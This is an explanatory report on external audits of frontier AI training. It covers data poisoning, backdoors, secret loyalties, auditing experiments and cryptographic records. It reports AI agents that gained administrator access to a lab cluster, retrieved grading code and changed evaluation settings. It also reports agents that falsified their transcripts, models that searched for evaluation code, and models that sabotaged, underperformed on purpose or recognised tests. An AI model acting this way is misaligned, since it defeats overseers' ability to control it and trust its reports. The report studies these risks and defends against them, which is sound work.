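# External audit and attestation of how frontier AI labs train their models

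## What is being checked, and why outsiders would check it

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. They publish descriptions of how they train their models, but almost nobody outside the labs can check those descriptions. External audit and attestation are proposed ways to do so. An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An attestation is a practitioner's signed opinion on whether another party's statement is fair. Either would address whether a lab produced a given model the way it says it did, and whether anybody interfered with the process.

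Interference with AI models matters more as more people rely on them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, cites an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. If someone deliberately changes the behaviour of a model used by many offices, the same fault appears wherever the model runs.

### How a frontier model is made

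A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust step by step until the model's outputs fit what the training rewards. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so nobody can inspect it the way a programmer inspects source code. A malicious change at any stage ends up mixed into the same weights as everything else.

A lab starts by gathering text and code, much of it from the public internet, and filtering out junk and harmful material. Outsiders can plant text in this data without breaking into the lab's systems. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Very little text may be enough. Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models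 ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights with just 250 malicious documents. Outsiders have no way to know whether their text will survive the filters, but an employee who maintains the filters does.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across this collection. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment in training, and log how well each one predicts text it has not seen. The log makes crude sabotage easy to spot, because setting weights to zero or adding random noise to them would leave visible gaps or a sudden jump in the error rate.

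Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In an August 2026 technical report on a security incident, OpenAI describes post-training as the stage where much of a model's behaviour takes shape. It is also the stage where one person has the most leverage. The data are mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, but an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think labs probably vet these datasets less strictly than the public data used in pretraining.

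The grader is as sensitive as the training data, because an engineer could bias a model without writing any biased examples by editing the grader to score answers favouring one company slightly higher. Rewards can also shape a model's habits when nobody intends it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which a model increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training then reinforced the habit.

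Reading the training data afterwards may not expose an attack. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite work on "inductive backdoors", where a model learns a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from data that contains neither.

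Staff then compare the saved checkpoints on tests and choose one to release. At this point an attacker can train a corrupted model elsewhere and replace the legitimate weights with its weights. Banerjee and Aarne favour defending against this with a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The lab signs each checkpoint's fingerprint and checks it at every handover. A matching fingerprint proves that two files are the same, but it isn't evidence that the lab made the first one honestly.

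At release, the lab puts the chosen checkpoint on servers, together with written instructions and monitoring software. Training may continue after that. If the lab trains on user ratings, attackers can coax bad answers out of the model and reward them with a "thumbs up". Anyone checking the training therefore has to specify which checkpoint the check covers, and up to what date.

### Integrity, backdoors and secret loyalties

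Training-process integrity means that a model came only from the authorised data, code and steps, with no secret changes. It is narrower than safety. A lab could follow its own plan exactly and still produce a model that cheats, as OpenAI's account of reinforced cheating suggests, and an examiner would be right to confirm the integrity of that run.

A model with a backdoor acts normally until a particular trigger switches on a hidden behaviour. For example, it might insert a subtle security flaw when its input contains a certain phrase or signs that it is working on a government codebase.

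A secret loyalty is a deliberately trained, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one person or organisation, called the model's principal. Suppose a chief executive has a trusted engineer add a few thousand examples to the post-training data. The finished model helps everyone competently, but when officials ask it to compare suppliers or draft a rule, its answers slightly favour what the executive wants. If someone asks whether it has such a bias, it answers no. The definition requires secrecy because customers could object or go elsewhere if the lab announced that its model promotes the company's products.

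Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "secret loyalty" for the most capable version, a model that schemes for its principal across many situations without needing a trigger. Others also use it for models that favour a principal only under specific conditions. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the same method of attack may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, since the same poisoned data could create a simple bias in a weak model and independent strategy in a strong one. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for sustained scheming but might soon acquire both. Their assessment of those models quickly became outdated, given what AI agents did at OpenAI in July 2026.

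### Who might tamper

Executives have the most to gain from a loyal model and the authority to have one made. They can often override security controls, and they can pass off unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to peak after a sudden jump in capability, when whoever directs the leading model holds an advantage that no institution has yet adapted to. A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups brought attention to the same danger.

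Engineers and researchers have less authority than executives but better access, because they handle the data, the training code and the weights every day. Their actions also attract less notice. The law may only partly deter them. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act covers insiders who act for a foreign government. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no test of that statute against employees who corrupt a model through their legitimate access.

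Among intruders, hostile states are the strongest candidates because they have large budgets, hold undisclosed software flaws they can exploit, and have sabotaged industrial systems before. Banerjee and Aarne rate them the most likely attackers overall. States can also recruit an employee, so an outside attacker may work through an insider. Terrorist groups might try cruder attacks on public data. Ordinary criminals have little reason to try, because stealing the weights or holding data to ransom pays better.

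AI agents belong on the list because labs now use them to write code and run experiments. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. An agent with goals of its own could try to pass them to its successor. In July 2026, by OpenAI's account, OpenAI agents running in cybersecurity tests gained full administrator access on one of the company's research clusters. On July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Graders also steer reinforcement learning, so an agent with access to one during training could influence what the next model learns.

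### The parts of an attestation

Accountants have long had a way for one party to vouch for another's statement, called an assurance engagement. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says it involves three separate parties. The responsible party answers for the information being examined, the practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion, and the intended users rely on that conclusion. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party. According to ICAEW, the international standard ISAE 3000 (Revised) requires five elements: this three-party relationship, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

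For a frontier model, the responsible party would be the lab's management, which might state that it trained the model on specified datasets, with specified code, in a specified order, and that two authorised people approved every change. The criteria let an outsider judge that statement. An examiner can't test "We trained the model responsibly", but can test a rule that no dataset enters post-training without two recorded approvals, because a single counterexample would show that the lab broke it.

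The practitioner then looks for evidence, such as approval records, access logs, signed checkpoints and interviews, and may repeat part of the training. Some of this evidence may be false, and AI agents are a new source of false evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the July incident, found that agents had researched how to forge or delete the transcripts of their own work. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record by running a different command from the one it showed. An examiner who relies on logs therefore has to check which people or systems could write to them.

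The opinion goes to the people who need it, such as corporate customers, government buyers, insurers or the public. They can commission the work themselves instead of leaving it to the lab. ICAEW notes that when the subject is an outside service provider, the practitioner's client is normally the user of the service. Similarly, a ministry that buys access to a model could hire the practitioner itself, provided the lab agreed to open its records.

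People often also use "audit" to mean model evaluation, certification or government inspection. In model evaluation, testers give the finished model questions and tasks and score what it does. The limits of this method are a large part of the case for checking the training process as well. Certification measures an organisation against a published standard and usually lasts for a fixed period. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organisations manage AI. A lab could hold this certificate while one of its training runs was corrupt, because the certificate covers the management system and not a particular model. Government inspectors rely on legal powers. They need no prior statement from the company, may demand documents it would rather not hand over, and report to an authority that can impose penalties.

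The METR inquiry fits none of these. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. OpenAI defined the dates in scope, and the compromise of its own infrastructure fell outside them. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its task did not include confirming the claims in it, as an attestation would have.

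### When the suspect runs the company

Labs already have security teams and internal reviews. These can work well against an intruder or a disloyal junior engineer, because management wants the culprit caught. Banerjee and Aarne grant that companies also have reputational reasons to prevent such failures. None of this helps much if the person under suspicion is the chief executive or the head of research. That person may be able to suspend controls, explain away log entries or influence the review, and the reviewers may owe their jobs to him or her.

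Even an honest lab cannot prove its honesty by publishing a reassuring statement, because a dishonest lab would publish the same one. To tell the two apart, outsiders need evidence that the labs' executives do not control.

The likelihood of such a betrayal is debatable. Banerjee and Aarne reason from the older corporate scandals of Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Today, an executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would probably need help from skilled engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. That protection weakens as AI agents take over the work, since one person with enough access could then direct the whole job.

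The same scandals show that outside checks can fail. Enron's external auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts for years and did not expose the fraud early, because it earned large fees from the company. Regulators tested Volkswagen's cars but did not catch the fraud early, because Volkswagen could predict the test and the cars' software recognised it and cut emissions while it lasted.

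## Who proposed outside checks on training, and what they asked for

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. It proposed measures for labs and governments, including outside audits of training. Finnveden had touched on the subject in January 2024 in Forethought's *Project Ideas*, which warned that a thirtyfold speed-up in technological growth could bring rapid and destabilising changes in power.

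The three authors think a lab's own leaders are the people most likely to plant a secret loyalty. In their example, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to make the next generation of models loyal to the executive. Each generation then passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually some of the models run military equipment. Tests by the armed forces at the time of purchase could come too late, because loyal models inside the lab could already have put great effort into passing them. Checks therefore have to start inside the lab and cover models that it uses but never sells.

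### Access to the model and its records

Forethought recommends "alignment audits", which are investigations into whether a model has hidden objectives. Auditors would get comprehensive access to the model's internals and its training data. Ideally the lab would also give them:

- the code for the training algorithms
- the code that generated the training data
- the detailed commit history of that code, which records each change to it
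- logs of other relevant information

The paper argues that planting a secret loyalty may take very specific techniques, which someone with full details of the code and data could spot much more easily. A tester who has only the finished model must guess whom it might serve and what would trigger the loyalty. An auditor with the commit history can ask why an engineer changed a grader the night before a run, or why a script produced thousands of examples that no project needed. The script may also reveal more than its output, since poisoned examples can look harmless. These checks depend on the tampering having left a trace in records that nobody has altered.

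Casper and colleagues had already argued for deep access in a 2024 paper that Forethought cites. They said rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which lets an auditor question a model and read its answers but not look inside it.

The coup report asks labs to share information about their models' capabilities, who uses them and with how much computing power, and what safeguards are in place. Some of this would go only to trusted recipients, such as officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies. Auditors would also provide something close to an attestation, confirming that the information is accurate and that any redactions are appropriate, so that officials without technical training could hold the labs to account.

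Under the proposal, the auditors would ideally be independent third parties, to keep conflicts of interest small. If a lab refuses to give outsiders full access, the fallback is for internal teams to audit with greater access and external auditors with less. That could work well against a rogue engineer, but it is much weaker against a chief executive, who employs the internal teams.

Auditors also need to be skilled enough to detect secret loyalties. Forethought wants labs to share detection research with them, along with the most powerful AI systems for doing AI research, so that nobody can build a loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect. A single national AI project would make this harder, because it could know far more than anyone else about creating and detecting secret loyalties, and the AI systems it used for its own audits might themselves be disloyal. Forethought also proposes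 that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions to test whether the audits and security measures catch it.

The report recommends that governments use procurement terms, regulation and legislation to require labs to take these measures. It recommends having them in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup, but sets no calendar date.

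### Could a leader simply remove the checks?

A leader who intends to seize power has a strong reason to remove the auditors first, and may have the authority to do it. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk and gives several replies.

One reply is that a leader cannot remove some checks. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and a company cannot abolish government oversight. Even when a leader can remove a check, doing so takes information or influence away from other powerful people, who may join forces to keep it. This reply is convincing for audits that a law or contract requires. It is less convincing for a voluntary audit, which the lab can decline to renew, although the auditor would at least notice. Government oversight also helps little if the plotter is the head of state, so the authors want several government bodies involved, including the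 legislature.

Another reply is that a leader will struggle to justify dropping a well-established measure that barely slows researchers down. This gives labs a good reason to develop audits that cause little friction. But a leader may be able to defeat an audit just by leaving one training run out of its scope, and labs already have a say in scope, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the July 2026 incident.

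The authors also suggest that many would-be plotters may be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. Removing the easy chances might then prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could still get around the checks. This idea fits exclusive access to a powerful model, which a person can end up with unplanned, better than it fits secret loyalties, which somebody has to plant on purpose. Audits could still deter a person who is tempted but afraid of being caught.

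Finally, they reply that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to support protections now. This argument weakens once one lab pulls clearly ahead, because its leaders then know who stands to gain.

Together these replies support the authors' modest claim that even marginal improvements would notably reduce the risk. They leave a gap, however, because if a loyal model can pass its loyalty on, a plotter needs to escape the checks for only one training run and can restore them afterwards. Continuous audits would not prevent this, but any missing period would be a warning sign.

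### Auditing approvals and tracking data

Dave Banerjee, who later co-wrote *AI Integrity*, proposed a narrower check in October 2025. He points out in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that a disloyal copy of a model is of little use to a plotter until the lab adopts it as its main model, so he focuses on how labs approve models. He wants an audit trail that nobody can alter, sign-off from several independent teams, and regular external audits of the whole deployment process. He also wants labs to keep the weights of retired models so that auditors can examine them later.

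An auditor doing this job would mainly check approvals, which is easier than searching a model for hidden motives. Banerjee thinks most of the security measures, such as tamper-proof logs and multi-party authorisation, need little new research, and that labs mainly have to implement them and accept some loss of productivity. He considers auditing models and filtering data fundamentally difficult. His assessment is a reason to start with the process, since an auditor can already establish whether the right teams signed, although their signatures don't prove that the model they approved was free of hidden motives.

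Davidson proposed that labs keep tamper-proof records of all the data that goes into training in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which he describes as a rough research note. Under his preferred plan, labs would also audit the trained model and stop anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. The records are meant to stop an attacker from slipping in unrecorded data and to give auditors a complete set to search afterwards. Davidson suspected in January 2026 that frontier labs only audited the trained model. If he was right, an auditor given every dataset a lab had on file could not have known whether anything was missing.

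Davidson thinks labs will more likely than not track all their data by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because capable AI will make the engineering easier. He is less hopeful if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and he expects that audits without data tracking will not be enough in the end. His plan sets out what a lab should do for itself, but any outside auditor would need the same records.

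He also warns that an attacker who can practise against the auditors' techniques may have a very strong advantage, so labs might need to restrict who knows the details. Outside auditors could help by keeping some of their tests from the lab's staff, which would make it harder to prepare for the tests as Volkswagen did.

### Government red teams and voluntary standards

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise red-team exercises, write voluntary security standards, set up a centre for sharing threat information, and fund research. They do not ask it to make audits mandatory.

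In the exercises, intelligence agencies would try to break into labs' data stores, computing clusters and development systems. Private security firms would separately try to corrupt models, using test copies because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure. The weaknesses the team found led to what eventually became US Cyber Command.

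The programme would begin with one or two volunteer labs and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. None of the other three recommendations comes as close to a mandate. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons with the participating companies, so customers would not learn which lab had failed.

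The standards would come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes technical standards. Banerjee and Aarne explicitly prefer them to mandatory audits, because companies could choose protections that suit their own risks while government buyers gained a benchmark. They propose three levels of protection:

- The lowest would defend against criminal groups and disgruntled employees, with about ten professionals and up to $1 million.
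- The middle level would defend against many foreign intelligence agencies, with about 100 people and up to $10 million.
- The highest would defend against the most capable states, with 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion.

This scale describes the threat from spies better than the threat from executives, because a chief executive can corrupt the company's own model without a large budget or team. Still, the standards could give auditors criteria to test a lab against. They would cover where data came from, who may change it, how the lab fingerprints its models, and how it can prove to users that it trained a model on a particular model spec, the document that describes how the model should behave.

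The information-sharing centre would bring together labs, data centre operators and security agencies, with legal protection so labs could discuss attacks without breaching competition law. The research money would fund three programmes on detecting corrupted models, securing the infrastructure and safely using models that nobody can fully trust. Neither proposal would have an outsider confirm how a lab trained a given model.

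### Controls that apply to executives

Later in 2026, a research agenda dealt with executives more directly. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to handle loyalties that a lab discloses. They call for technical solutions to secret loyalties, which are meant to escape that scrutiny. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises their five proposed lines of research, including measuring how well existing defences work and finding ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

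They also advise labs to treat the integrity of the training pipeline as a security problem and to give nobody, including executives, access based on trust alone. They recommend that internal safety audits test whether a model favours particular principals, and that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get their evaluation tools from someone other than the maker of the system being tested.

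The coup report had already called for security that can withstand the most senior insiders, with different teams controlling different stages of development. In a footnote, Forethought also proposes excluding executives and post-training staff from the group that gets early access to AI with strong hacking abilities, because they are well placed to plant a loyalty in a model. A lab would struggle to enforce such rules on its own, but an outside auditor could at least check whether anyone had granted exceptions.

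These proposals come from a small circle of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Banerjee says that his post draws heavily on the coup report, and Davidson commented on drafts of both that post and *AI Integrity*. The proposals still differ on whether outside checks should be compulsory. Later proposals are more detailed. The AI Assurance Levels of January 2026 grade how much confidence an audit can give, and in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would place evaluators inside labs.

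| Proposer | Who would check | What they would check | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, coup report | Independent auditors, or internal teams with deeper access than outsiders | Model internals and training data; ideally also code, commit history and logs | Yes, through procurement, regulation and legislation |
| Banerjee | Independent teams within the lab, and external auditors | How the lab approves models for deployment | A policy for labs to adopt |
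| Forethought, data-poisoning note | The lab | The trained model, all training data, and whether anyone has swapped the deployed model | A policy for labs to adopt |
| Banerjee and Aarne, red teams | Intelligence agencies and private security firms | Whether attackers can break in or corrupt a model | Voluntary at first; possibly mandatory for some labs by the third year |
| Banerjee and Aarne, NIST standards | Labs, with government buyers using the standards as a benchmark | Security of development and deployment | No |
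| Kwon and colleagues | Internal safety auditors | Whether a model favours particular principals | A policy for labs to adopt |

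## Why testing the finished model is not enough

A sceptic could argue that auditing a model's training is unnecessary, because anyone worried about a hidden loyalty could question the finished model, give it simulated work and watch what it does. The lab would not have to open its records, and the tests could catch harmful behaviour whatever its cause.

The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign models. An AI agent tested the models in about 700 kinds of scenario. A human researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because its summaries of thousands of conversations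 left out evidence from single ones.

However, the team had not trained these saboteur models to hide their sabotage. Someone who plants a secret loyalty wants it to survive this kind of test.

### The blind auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

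The model was a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and its objective was to do whatever reward models, the automated graders used in reinforcement learning, would score highly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it acquired this objective. The model's training data included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason. An investigator could therefore notice many odd behaviours without finding the motive for them.

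*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model through an API, a software interface for exchanging text with it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts this team with one that had the model's weights and training data and succeeded.

Training data seems to have been central to the result. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that in the company's earlier experiments, the interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, succeeded by helping auditors trace the strange behaviour to the data behind it. An auditor who sees chocolate in an unlikely recipe has found a symptom, and if they can also search the data for "reward model", they may find the Oxford documents that caused it.

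Questioning the model did occasionally work. Marks and colleagues also prompted it outside its usual role as an assistant, and two such methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, then rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3, where both methods almost never worked. An auditor who relies on such a method cannot know in advance whether it will work on the model being audited.

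The experiment was small, with only four teams, and their members may have differed in skill. The losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game could not show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

### Comparing auditors by what they can see

AI agents can replay the same game many times without remembering the answer, which makes comparisons easier. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents' success depended most on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate their ability.

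One detail of that work suggests that even the interpretability tools depended on the data. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. They could win when the autoencoder's training data was the same as the target model's, but failed when it left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the tool may have been little more than a complicated way to search for the incriminating text.

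*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) separates the types of access more cleanly. It studies services that let customers train a commercial model further on their own data, which a malicious customer can use to remove the model's safeguards. An AI auditor examined eight maliciously trained models and five benign ones, 20 times each with every set of tools. The table gives the share of malicious cases the auditor caught at a 1% false-alarm rate on the benign ones.

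| What the auditor could use | Malicious cases caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model, before and after the extra training | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Questions and the training data | 20.3% |
| Questions, the training data and harmful requests tailored to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

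The data helped most when the auditor used it to decide what to test. In one case, the auditor read three training examples, learned the cipher in them, and asked both versions of the model, in that cipher, how to make a bomb. Only the maliciously trained version gave a harmful answer. A tester without the data would have had no reason to try that cipher.

Removing only the ability to run code cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2%, but made almost no difference at a 5% false-alarm rate. Pooling ten audits raised the detection rate for questions plus data from 20.3% to 50.7%. Even the best set of tools missed more than four in ten malicious cases.

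Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found the same pattern with a narrow loyalty planted in a model. Auditors who could only talk to the model and did not know whom it was loyal to failed to find the loyalty, but screening the training data flagged planted examples.

### What has improved, and for whom

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, a tool that made auditors less dependent on training data. It translates a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, into a written description. A second model tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

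In a new round of the auditing game, agents using a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without it, they did so less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This result weakens any claim that an auditor must have the data, but it gives the sceptic little support, because the tool needs access to the model's internals. The tool also invents details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) describes changes that reduced its false claims and improved its results on auditing tests, but also reports that longer training could make some results worse.

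More data did not always help Anthropic's agents. Those with only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than those that also had the post-training data. The second group assumed that the problem came from post-training and mostly searched there. An auditor who gets a lab's entire archive could make the same mistake.

The sceptic's strongest evidence is AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, one of them a slant towards Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator tried to identify the hidden behaviours using 13 different sets of tools, with ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat, and up to 58.0% of the time when a second AI model supplied many varied prompts, which was better than with any tool that looked inside the model. But none of the 13 sets included training data, so we can't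 tell from these results how much the data would have helped. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Other results on internal access are just as mixed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that three such tools all helped an auditing agent find a planted racial bias, but one of them made a planted age bias harder to find. In another 2026 experiment, Anthropic asked AI agents to judge whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

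What auditors need also depends on whether they trust the developer. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching this deception, but more queries and computing power mattered more than that access for measuring bias between two groups. Both tasks used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. A lab could easily deceive auditors this way because it controls what its API returns.

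A determined developer can deceive even auditors who hold the model's weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform. The auditors could look inside five models but did not know how they had been trained. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one model correctly. They missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three benign models. In a second phase, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full ability of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved benign ones too, so it was better for removing underperformance than for proving that someone had caused it.

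Testing also becomes less reliable if models can tell when they are being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic's tool found signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of cases, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in a sample of real use. The tool makes mistakes, but the gap is large. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

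### Harmful data can look harmless

An auditor with all the training data may still miss the problem. In the malicious datasets that Egler and colleagues used, each example looked harmless on its own, so filters that check one example at a time caught none of the attacks. One dataset contained only sequences of numbers that a misaligned model had written. The auditor caught this attack least often, and even when it did, it had often misread the prompts as an attempt to get past the model's safeguards.

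Malicious training examples are harder to find in large datasets. When they made up 1% of a dataset, the auditor struggled to find them by sampling and succeeded only with summaries of the whole set. Frontier labs train on far more data than any customer uploads. Close inspection also produces false alarms, because benign training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The auditor sometimes gave high risk scores to a model that researchers had trained on ordinary Kashmiri text, because the model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

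There may be no bad example to find. Anthropic cautions that the data that caused a model's misalignment may be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible. In OpenAI's run that reinforced cheating, the rewards caused the problem.

### What records of the process add

Records of how a lab built a model can show whether anyone authorised a dataset, which is easier to establish than what the dataset does to the model. An auditor may not know what a file of number sequences will teach a model, but can still ask who created the file, which model wrote it and who approved its use. If nobody can explain how the file got into post-training, the auditor has found a breach of the lab's own rules.

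An unexplained change also gives testers something specific to investigate, as the training examples did for Egler's auditor. If a model cannot edit an approval record, it cannot make the record look better by behaving well during a test.

Records cannot replace tests of the model, because an authorised process can still produce a bad model and the people who approve a dataset may be part of a plot. Records and tests work best together. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a non-native speaker, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. The training data thus explained a behaviour that tests had revealed. Approval records alone would probably not have revealed the behaviour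 or its cause, since the fault looks like an accident.

None of these experiments tested approval records or change histories directly, so the case for using such records rests more on reasoning than on measured results. Whenever auditors in the experiments received training data, it was the real data, which may not be true at a lab. A dishonest lab could remove the incriminating file from a dataset before handing it over. To notice the missing file, an auditor would need a prior statement of everything that was supposed to go into the model.

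## What a declared training process must specify

A declared process is a lab's written statement of how it trained, or will train, a given model, in enough detail for someone else to check. The lab needs one before an audit because an auditor can only confirm a statement that could turn out to be false. Stronger verification technology does not remove this need. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes cryptographic proofs of training, calls verification "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

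### The model, its ancestors and its data

The lab first has to identify the model and its ancestors. Post-training starts from an earlier checkpoint, and a loyalty in that checkpoint could survive even if every later step was clean. In *Attestream* (2026), a design for tracking training data on a shared ledger, each model's record links to its predecessor's, so a reader can trace the whole ancestry. An auditor would check that the file each run started from has the same fingerprint as the file the previous run produced.

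These fingerprints are hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number, so a lab can publish the fingerprint of a secret dataset, and an auditor who later sees the data can check whether it is the same file.

For large datasets, the lab can combine many fingerprints (hashes) into one. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a method in which the lab hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. The lab signs that final hash. It can then show that a document was in the declared set by supplying the document's hash and the other hash used at each pairing. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's sample record, this takes about 24 hashes.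 The proof doesn't rule out that the lab also trained on documents it didn't declare.

The lab would also state each dataset's source, the filters it applied, and how often training used the data. Frequency matters because a small file can have a large influence if the run repeats it fifty times. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable web address and a timestamp for public data, logging every change to a dataset, and examining data from outside suppliers more closely. An auditor can hash the files again and rerun the filters. Confirming who wrote the examples is harder, because a hash doesn't identify the author.

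If an AI model wrote the data, the lab has to name the model. Banerjee and Aarne explain that this matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's data acquires one of that model's traits even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. This happens only if both models come from the same base model, so an auditor who knows the ancestry of both can identify the risk even when nothing in the text looks suspicious.

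### Code, runs and graders

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a developer could record about a run besides its data:

- the training scripts and their exact version
- the versions of the software libraries
- settings such as the learning rate, batch size and random seeds
- the type of chip and its software
- the start and end times, a fingerprint of the logs, and fingerprints of the resulting files

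They would tie these claims to the finished model's fingerprint, so that nobody could attach an honest record to a different model. An auditor could check the code version against the approvals in the code repository, and the times against the computing cluster's job records.

Auditors also have good reason to want signed logs, since METR found AI agents falsifying parts of their own transcripts. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) points out that popular experiment trackers, such as Weights & Biases, typically produce unauthenticated metadata.

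The lab should list every run, including those it abandoned or repeated. A checkpoint from an abandoned run may later be used to start another run or to generate its training data. Repeated runs could also be rehearsals, in which someone adjusts a hidden loyalty until the model passes the lab's tests. If the job scheduler numbers every run consecutively, the auditor can investigate any number missing from the list.

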